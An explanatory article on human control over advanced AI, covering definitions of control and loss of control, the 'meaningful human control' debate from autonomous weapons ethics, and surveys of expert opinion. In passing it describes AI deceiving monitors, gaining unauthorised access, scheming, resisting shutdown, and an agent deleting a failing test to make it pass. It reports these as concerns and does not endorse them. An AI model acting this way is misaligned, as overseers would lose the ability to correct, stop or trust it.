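# Human control over advanced AI: why most experts want to keep it, and how competition between developers makes that difficult

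## What human control over advanced AI means

Human control over advanced AI is the lasting ability of people to direct, correct and stop highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with enough understanding to do so on purpose. Many AI researchers, company leaders and governments believe people should keep this ability as the systems improve. They agree much less about how likely people are to lose it and how to prevent that. The subject draws on computer science, control engineering, the ethics of weapons and the philosophy of moral responsibility, and writers in these fields do not always mean the same thing by "control".

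### The systems in question

The advanced AI discussed here is general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images or computer code. Developers train such a model by having computers adjust a very large number of numerical settings until the model's outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so developers have to test the finished model to find out what it will do.

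A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. There are few frontier developers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a late-2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces.

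A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, but an AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). It may write a program, run it, read the error and try again without a person approving each step. If an agent issues a mistaken command, the command takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's mistaken answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

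One way to measure what AI agents can do is by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about thirty minutes, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Developers have since released considerably more capable systems, so the thirty-minute figure is now too low. Performance was also uneven. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

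People debating control are often concerned with AI systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all people at nearly all cognitive tasks. One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of producing their more capable successors. An AI race is competition in which each developer or state moves faster than it would choose to if its rivals also slowed down. People who study such races often assume a safety-speed trade-off, meaning that the time and resources a developer spends on safety delay it relative to its rivals.

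### Control and its neighbours

Human control over an AI system means a lasting ability to understand, direct, correct and stop it. Directing a system means deciding what it works on and within what limits. Correcting it means changing its goals or behaviour after it has started, including when the people in charge have changed their minds. Stopping it means halting it and keeping it halted, which is harder with an agent that has started other programs on other machines than with a chatbot. The definition includes understanding because people must do the other three deliberately, and somebody who presses buttons at random affects a machine without controlling it. "Lasting" excludes an ability that people have over this year's system but will not have over its successor. People need not exercise control all the time to have it, just as a driver who has not touched the brake for an hour can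 still use it.

Oversight means people watching and checking what an AI system does. It helps them control the system, but only if they also have the power to intervene.

An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if they do not. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk, and irrelevant to each other if neither happens. A misaligned system can still be under human control. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. The chatbot was misaligned in a small way, but the airline could still correct it or take it down.

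Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, whereas control is a relation between the system and particular people. A perfectly corrigible system is out of control if nobody is able to shut it down or correct it. People can also control a system that resists, provided it is too weak to stop them. Chin and colleagues use the word "corrigibility" a little more widely, to cover any difficulty in changing the goals an AI system works towards. This includes difficulties that come from people, such as when an organisation's aims change but it is unwilling to replace a system it paid a great deal for.

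Loss of control means AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. In active loss, the AI system undermines control, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it or by gaining access that nobody granted. In passive loss, people hand control over by no longer checking the system's work, forgetting how to do the work themselves, or letting an institution depend on the system so heavily that nobody would consider switching it off. Most definitions that Chin and colleagues collect concern an AI system that human oversight fails to constrain, and some mention "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. The best-known account of passive loss is gradual disempowerment, from Kulveit and colleagues (2025).

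Passive loss of control starts with ordinary uses of AI. One study that Chin and colleagues cite linked continuous use of AI by endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, to a fall in the rate at which they detected adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and cut its headcount. It later conceded that it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna could reverse its decision because it could still find people who knew how to do the job. The endoscopists' case is more worrying because the skill that declined is the one doctors need to notice when the AI has missed something.

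### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues complain that people who warn about losing control seldom define it first. Their own definition describes the people who might lose control and does not mention machines. People are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues shorten this to setting and getting goals, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of states, any of which would do. By this definition, nobody is in control of the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A person who plans to win the lottery honestly is not in control either, because no method achieves that reliably.

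In this definition of control, an "entity" is whatever sets a goal, and a "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach it. An entity may be a person, a company, a parliament or, if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, an AI agent. The function *f*(*g*, *s*) takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" when *g* is plausible and *s* can reliably bring it about. An entity controls *g* if it has available some system *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It can therefore control a goal without controlling every sub-goal beneath it. For example, a delivery company that loses a truck in an accident has lost control of that truck's round, but it still gets the parcels to its customers by sending another truck.

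Control requires four things, as in a heated office building. Someone must be able to set the target temperature and change it later. There must be a working control loop, in which a thermostat repeatedly senses the temperature, determines whether heat is needed, and intervenes by switching the boiler on. The boiler must have enough capacity to counter any disturbance from its environment, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A boiler that copes with an ordinary winter but fails in a blizzard lacks this capacity. So does a powerful boiler that its owner has locked at half power to save fuel, because only the capacity a system will use counts. Finally, the parts must work toward the same goal as the whole, which is what alignment means here.

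Capacity and alignment often work against each other. A delivery company that gives its drivers strict rules makes them more predictable but less able to improvise when a road closes. Similarly, each permission that developers withhold from an AI agent removes both a way for it to go wrong and a way for it to be useful.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. This follows from requisite variety, because AI can reduce what people are able to handle, as with the endoscopists, or increase what they have to handle. Neither effect requires superintelligence. Fake evidence for a court case now costs very little to generate, while verifying evidence remains expensive. Scientific journals and conferences face the same imbalance with machine-written papers. A court swamped with fake evidence can no longer serve its purpose reliably, so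 it has lost control of its goal even though no AI system has taken over the court or aimed to.

The account is useful for describing passive loss of control, which definitions built around a rebellious machine tend to miss, but it is also very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that people who miss trains and governments that lose elections have lost control too, and they conclude that a claim about control is not very informative unless it specifies whose control and at what level. That seems right, but a definition this broad does less than it could to separate ordinary failures from the irreversible one that most worries AI researchers. A larger difference is that most of the literature is about control over the AI system itself, while Chin and colleagues do not require people to control AI systems at all, so long as they keep control of the things they care about. It is possible to have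 one kind of control without the other.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and military lawyers dealt with the question of human control before AI developers did. Autonomous weapons, once launched, select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which required such weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a 2020 study, describes this as arguably the first official reference to human control over these weapons. The campaign group Article 36 then helped to establish "meaningful human control" as the usual name for the demand that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Denmark told other governments that all use of force must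 meet this standard. By November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

*Meaningful human control* (2021) observes that many authors agree people need some form of control over AI agents but disagree about what makes it meaningful. In the context of weapons, *Meaningful human command* (2023) called the term "meaningful human control" contentious and asked whether anyone could have such control over actions at machine speed. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select human targets and apply force to them.

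The most influential attempt at a theory came from two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that control requires more than a human presence, since an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. They draw on the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had asked what kind of control over an action makes a person responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza answered that the process behind the action must respond to reasons and must be the agent's own. A person acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, while a person brainwashed by others may respond to reasons perfectly well but fails the second, because the reasons are not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both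 requirements from a single mind to a whole arrangement of people and machines.

The requirement they call tracking is that the arrangement respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is counterfactual, and they borrow it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, if the relevant fact is whether children are present at a target, the system must register children if they are there and not otherwise. Its behaviour must also change if the commanders' reasons change. Good results alone do not establish tracking. One image classifier distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it was relying on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

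The other requirement, tracing, is that at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do. That person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The requirement is not met if the two kinds of understanding are divided between different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them has meaningful control, even though they are all acting in good faith.

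In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro and others had argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda had replied that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch, even if no operator is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space. But they doubt that procedures are enough, because a person ordered to understand a complicated weapon may still not understand it. They also accept the uncomfortable implication that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the result she wanted, has meaningful human control over it. In their view, control is necessary but far from sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

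In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says the concept is meant to specify the right kind of control to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. Whether people can still change what the system does is a different concern. A commander who fully understands a missile, and fires it at a lawful target knowing that nobody can recall it, appears to satisfy both conditions even though she cannot stop it. That may be tolerable for a single missile, but for an advanced AI system that goes on acting for years, the power to stop it has to be a separate requirement.

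The conditions are also harder to meet with AI agents than with the machines that first prompted them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point and distinguishes proximal tracking, in which an agent responds to the immediate reason for a task, from distal tracking, in which it serves the purpose behind that reason. An agent may achieve only the first, as when it is told to make a failing software test pass and deletes the test. Tracing becomes harder too, because an agent that plans its own steps can choose a sequence that no designer or user had in mind.

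### Four test cases

An official may be required to approve every recommendation that an AI system makes, for example on welfare claims. If she approves them all without reading them, she does not control the decisions, even though she has the formal power to refuse a recommendation, send it back or suspend the system. She would approve a wrong recommendation just the same. Control lies with whoever sets the system's criteria, if they understand how the system applies them, and otherwise with nobody. This loss of control is passive, in that the AI system need not have sought it, and it is reversible for as long as she could start reading the recommendations again and make sense of them.

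Responsibility is a separate question. If she had time to read the files, she is responsible, much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he decided to drink. If her employer gave her a thousand a day, the employer is responsible. Something similar happened at Starbucks in South Korea in May 2026, when the company promoted a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had reportedly produced. According to press accounts cited by Chin and colleagues, the promotion went through seven people and four stages of approval, and some of those people signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval, so reading the attachments might not have caught it.

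If an AI system obeys one person perfectly, that person is in control, assuming he understands what his orders will lead to, and everyone else is not. The system is corrigible and aligned with its user, and a human can stop it at any moment, so anyone who finds the arrangement alarming is objecting to how control is distributed. Chin and colleagues treat control as always relative to somebody, and they note that a government can use AI to strengthen its own control at the expense of its citizens'. "Human control" is therefore an incomplete description of a goal unless it specifies which humans. Assuming that the person understands what his orders will lead to is also assuming a lot, because perfect obedience to an order does not guarantee the result he had in mind.

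The definitions disagree over a benevolent system that nobody can stop. Such a system might be aligned and run power grids, hospitals and food supplies in the way that people would want. If it keeps serving the goals people had when they built it, whatever they come to want later, they can no longer reset their goals and have lost control even on the account in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. If it instead follows them whenever they change their minds, they would seem to be in control on that account, because they set goals and achieve them. But this lasts only as long as the system's disposition does, and they would have no way to repair the system if that disposition drifted. In both cases, people lack control in the sense of directing, correcting and stopping the system. The system is in control, even though it treats them well, because they can direct it only as long as it allows them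 to.

In this case, tracing responsibility to a person would become harder over time. The designers who launched the system knowing what it could do might be answerable for it at first, but two generations later there might be nobody left who was. The kind of loss also depends on why nobody can stop the system. People have lost control actively if it would resist, and passively if it is perfectly corrigible and would stop at once, but hospitals would fail within an hour without it.

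An aircraft autopilot does most of the flying, but the pilot is in control because she chooses the destination, can change it, and can take over. She doesn't need to control each small movement of the wings to control the journey. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a harder case, the collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot defers to the machine by default because it reacts faster and coordinates with the other aircraft. She can still override it, and there are rules about when she should, for example when the other pilot has clearly overridden his own system.

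The pilot and the official both defer to a machine, but the pilot's deference is based on knowledge of where the machine is reliable, and she would stop deferring if the circumstances changed. Some of that knowledge is held by other people. She has a duty to check beforehand that the aircraft will let her do what she ought to do, and in checking she relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics having done their part. If the override failed because of a design fault that she could not have discovered, responsibility would pass to the designers, but she would still have lost control of the aircraft.

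## How far experts agree

The claim that most experts want people to keep control of advanced AI can mean four things: that they regard control as a goal, that they think people are likely to lose it, that they want more effort to go into safety research, or that they want AI development to slow down. A researcher can hold one of these views without the others. One who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool may take human control for granted, see almost no risk of losing it, and want development to go faster. Another may think loss of control fairly likely and still oppose a slowdown because she expects rival countries to carry on regardless. Pollsters have asked AI researchers a good deal about the risk of losing control, safety research and the pace of development, but almost nothing about whether they regard control as a goal.

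### Whether anyone has asked about the goal

None of the surveys of AI researchers below included a question on whether people should stay able to direct, correct and stop advanced AI. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC put a similar question to 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 80% called it "extremely" or "very" important for the United States to ensure that AI stays under human control. The Russian news agency Interfax, in *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*, puts the figure at 81%, against 5% who thought it unimportant, and gives similar figures for Democrats (86%) and Republicans (82%). The parties differed much more on pace, with 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thinking AI was moving too fast, according to Pointer.

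Nobody seems to have checked whether AI researchers would answer the same way. Perhaps survey designers expect nearly all of them to say yes. A bare yes would also reveal little, because one respondent might mean a company's ability to take down a faulty chatbot and another might mean humanity's ability to switch off a superintelligence. The claim that most experts want to keep control is therefore an inference from their answers to related questions and from the statements they have signed. It is reasonable, because people who want more research on the dangers of AI are unlikely to be content for everyone to lose control of it, but nobody can say what percentage of experts hold this view. A few writers reject the goal of keeping control, and none of these surveys shows how many researchers agree with them.

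### How likely researchers think the loss is

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news outlet, reports that the project wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at any of six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. The project then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

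In the question that newspapers quote most, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Portfolio, the mean answer in 2024 was 18.3% and the median 10%. AI Impacts pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. Of the researchers who answered, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

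This is the closest thing to an expert estimate of people permanently losing control, but it is only a rough match. It would include a pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help, even if no AI system had escaped anyone's control. It might also leave out a benevolent system that nobody could stop, if the respondent thought people would live well under it.

The median answer to the same question was 5% in 2023, so it doubled in fourteen months. This may reflect only a small change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them choose 10% or above. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2% in 2023. The two rounds also had different respondents and different response rates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received responses from 2,778 researchers, or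 15% of those successfully contacted.

Individual researchers' answers vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' answers with those that 1,321 researchers gave to the general version of the question in 2023. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. (The models' answers were much closer together, mostly between 3.5% and 15.8%.) Because the researchers disagree so much, it would be a mistake to report their median of 5% as the profession's estimate.

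One version of the question concerns control directly. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to critics of the survey, gives its wording as the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or similar disempowerment. In 2023 the median answer to this version was 10%, against 5% for the version about AI advances in general. As a group, the answers were inconsistent, because any catastrophe that uncontrollable AI causes is also one that AI advances cause. No individual contradicted themselves, since AI Impacts randomly assigned the versions to different people. Naming a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

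Most of these researchers are optimists. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Loss of control also looks less prominent when researchers rate it alongside other worries. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern various possible developments over the next thirty years deserved. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% gave one of these ratings to dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and growing inequality. Only 46% did so for powerful AI with badly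 set goals.

Researchers mention existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe, even less often when nobody prompts them. A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, then sorted the replies by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%) all came up more often.

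*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The 272 experts each chose the three of 24 kinds of risk that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). "Dangerous capabilities", probably the closest of the leading answers to loss of control, got 21.6%. Even the most common choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have got if everyone had picked at random. Because the question covered only the years to 2030, experts who expect humans to lose control later would also have had less reason to choose "dangerous capabilities".

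Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online survey of 103 authors of AI papers, which the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse of AI, 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose misalignment. But when asked how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% said "very plausible" and 33.3% said "somewhat plausible".

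A large share of researchers give a worrying probability when asked for one, but very few raise the subject themselves. Portfolio points out that the UCL result does not refute the AI Impacts figures, since a person can think an extreme risk is far from negligible and still worry more about other things from day to day. Still, someone who really believed that AI had a 10% chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity would presumably mention it before misinformation. Either many respondents expect the danger to be so distant that it does not trouble them now, or they are not very confident in their 10% estimate.

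Researchers who work closest to the most capable systems seem more worried, although the evidence comes from small, hand-picked groups. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

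The nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI developers after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative, because it recruited through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

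Well-known scientists disagree just as much in public. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as saying that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* includes two doubters. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that claims about an AI apocalypse are not. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, thinks an AI system trying to design and release a lethal virus would probably fail, because the steps must happen in the right order and under the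 right conditions.

### The dispute over method

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys object both to the questions and to who answers them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. It connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a danger on a par with nuclear weapons. Critics say this focus distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. They also object that most of the researchers AI Impacts invites never answer, and that those who worry about AI may be more likely to respond.

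In the *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation does not mention risk. In 2023 it described the subject as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 so that people without a special interest would take part too. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions about extinction. She also cites a 2003 analysis that would predict a response rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. The UCL team's survey, whose results critics often prefer, had a response rate of 4%.

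AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. This is Grace's best evidence that campaigners rushing to fill in the survey can't explain the result. She accepts that safety researchers probably take part more often than others, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject a great deal of thought. She also found that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes in either direction. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk.

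This reply deals with the suspicion that activists produced the numbers, but the same evidence raises another doubt. If people who can hardly remember thinking about a question give the same median answer as people who have studied it, the answer may be little more than a first guess. The reply also doesn't rule out a subtler kind of selection, since people who answer a survey about the future of AI may be readier to believe in dramatic futures, good or bad. In the 2024 round, about 760 researchers gave a probability of 10% or more. That is roughly 4% of the addresses AI Impacts contacted, and the survey alone cannot establish what the people who didn't reply think. It probably also undercounts people at frontier developers because, according to the survey team's explanation in Portfolio, these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

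An extreme case shows how much selection can affect survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI Impacts one to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, and their median was in the 40% to 60% range. The wording differed slightly from the AI Impacts question, which had been asked two years earlier, but most of the gap between the two results presumably came from who chose to attend.

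The wording of a question also affects the answers. In a 2023 study that Grace discusses, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people answered in percentages. Grace thinks this is unlikely to undermine her survey, because someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many respondents gave answers far above 5%. She adds that, as far as she knows, only this study has found the effect. Her point about the higher answers is a good one, but the result is still a reason to distrust the exact figures.

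AI Impacts has found that the wording of its questions greatly affects the forecasts it collects. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Others were asked a similar-sounding question, when machines could take over every occupation, and gave 2098. AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large.

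A careless summary can distort a survey's findings as much as a leading question can. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts, asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected it after readers pointed out that the survey had not asked for a probability.

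Grace calls the experts' predictions in her surveys inconsistent and unreliable, and admits that she cannot tell how much of the risk respondents assign to literal extinction and how much to lesser catastrophes. She thinks the surveys do refute the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. They seem strong enough for that, but they are too weak to settle whether the risk is 1% or 20%, and a policy that makes sense at only one of those figures would need better support.

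### Safety research and the speed of development

Researchers agree much more about safety research than about the risk. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 72% of respondents wanted society to give more or much more priority to safety research, which AI Impacts defines as research aimed at reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. Similarly, in a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also found that the experts divided roughly into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

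These are the best survey figures to suggest that most experts want human control, but they do not establish it by themselves. A researcher might want more safety research to stop chatbots from giving bad medical advice, without ever having thought about loss of control. Most respondents also lose nothing by supporting safety research, and many might benefit from it, since universities and grant-makers would need people to do the work.

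Researchers do not agree on how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic about humanity's future. Portfolio gives the 2024 answers as 34% for faster, 29% for the current speed and 34% for slower. The overall pattern changed little from 2023, when the figures were about 38%, 27% and 35%, though support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. If the answers to the two questions are comparable, at least 38% of the researchers wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress.

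For this question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual objection that slowing down would let a rival get ahead. A researcher who favoured a slowdown in principle but feared that China or a competing company would ignore it should have answered "slower". Even under this assumption, as many researchers wanted to speed up as to slow down. Those who wanted to speed up presumably value what AI could do for medicine or science, or do not think extra time would make it much safer.

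Other surveys, which asked different questions, have found more support for restraint. Tech Brew (2025) described one in which four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. This is a weaker position than wanting to slow down, because someone content with the current pace could also oppose speeding up. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, as Playtech reports, a narrow majority wanted frontier development to slow (39.2%) or halt temporarily (15.7%), while 25.5% would have kept the current pace.

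Cybernews ran its survey after a summer of serious security incidents at frontier developers, so opinion may really have changed since December 2024. But Playtech gives no response rate, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Confirming a change would require a new round of the AI Impacts survey with the same wording.

### Experts in other fields

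People who know a lot about governments or forecasting may know little about machine learning, so their answers reflect a different kind of expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute compares its panel of AI experts with the general public and with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed in 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this sooner, by 2028, and the median member of the public later, by 2037.

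The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance of two of the eight largest democracies sliding into authoritarian rule by 2040 if AI progress were rapid. Some of the more pessimistic panellists argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance and censorship tools. They were worried about governments using AI to control their citizens, which would require the AI to remain quite obedient.

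The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts, most of whom thought AI governance was failing. The experts split almost evenly over how many actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, with 46% expecting only a few and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups. The number matters for human control because governments would find it far easier to enforce common rules on a few developers than on dozens.

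The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 American national-security practitioners and policymakers between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) set out to learn what these people believe AI can do, because a mistaken belief could lead them to rely on it too much or too little. IST reports that 72% of them ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to national security, more than any other threat.

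Even so, IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. This is striking because their job is to keep their country ahead. However, it does not amount to support for slowing down, since each respondent set their own threshold, and a catastrophe could come from an adversary's use of AI as well as from loss of control. IST closed the survey before the public learned of the summer's incidents with frontier models. The report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure those incidents would have influenced the results.

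### What experts have signed

Signed statements address whether control is a goal more directly than surveys do, because the people who drafted them could use the word "control". But they are poor evidence of how many experts agree. Nobody knows how many people read a statement and declined to sign it, and those who sign may have different reasons.

The closest thing to a vote on keeping human control took place in January 2017 at a conference at Asilomar in California, to which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had invited AI researchers and others. The organisers kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Under one of the resulting 23, headed "Human Control", people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" in pursuit of human goals. Under another, on avoiding races, development teams should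 cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. This is very strong agreement, but only among people the institute had invited, and the human control principle is mild. It would allow people to delegate every decision to a machine they could never switch off, as long as they chose to do so freely.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to International Business Times Australia, the signatories include Yoshua Bengio, by some tallies the most cited living computer scientist. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The statement does not mention control or propose a remedy. People could sign it whether they feared a rebellious superintelligence or only that terrorists would use AI to design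 a virus. This helps explain why competitors and critics signed the same text, and it limits what can be inferred from their signatures.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, have produced more specific agreements. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including that none should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they put human control in the title of their statement. These meetings are small, and the organisers choose whom to invite. But the participants include some of the most senior computer scientists in both China and the West, which is evidence that concern about control is not confined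 to one country or company.

Scientists have also agreed on what to study. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, sorted research on AI safety into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment by monitoring them and intervening. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of a new edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, after a meeting that May. Its steering committee included Bengio and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University, an official of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier developers. They all took part as individuals, so the document does not bind their employers. Research priorities are also about the easiest thing for rivals to agree on, because agreeing on them doesn't require anyone to slow down.

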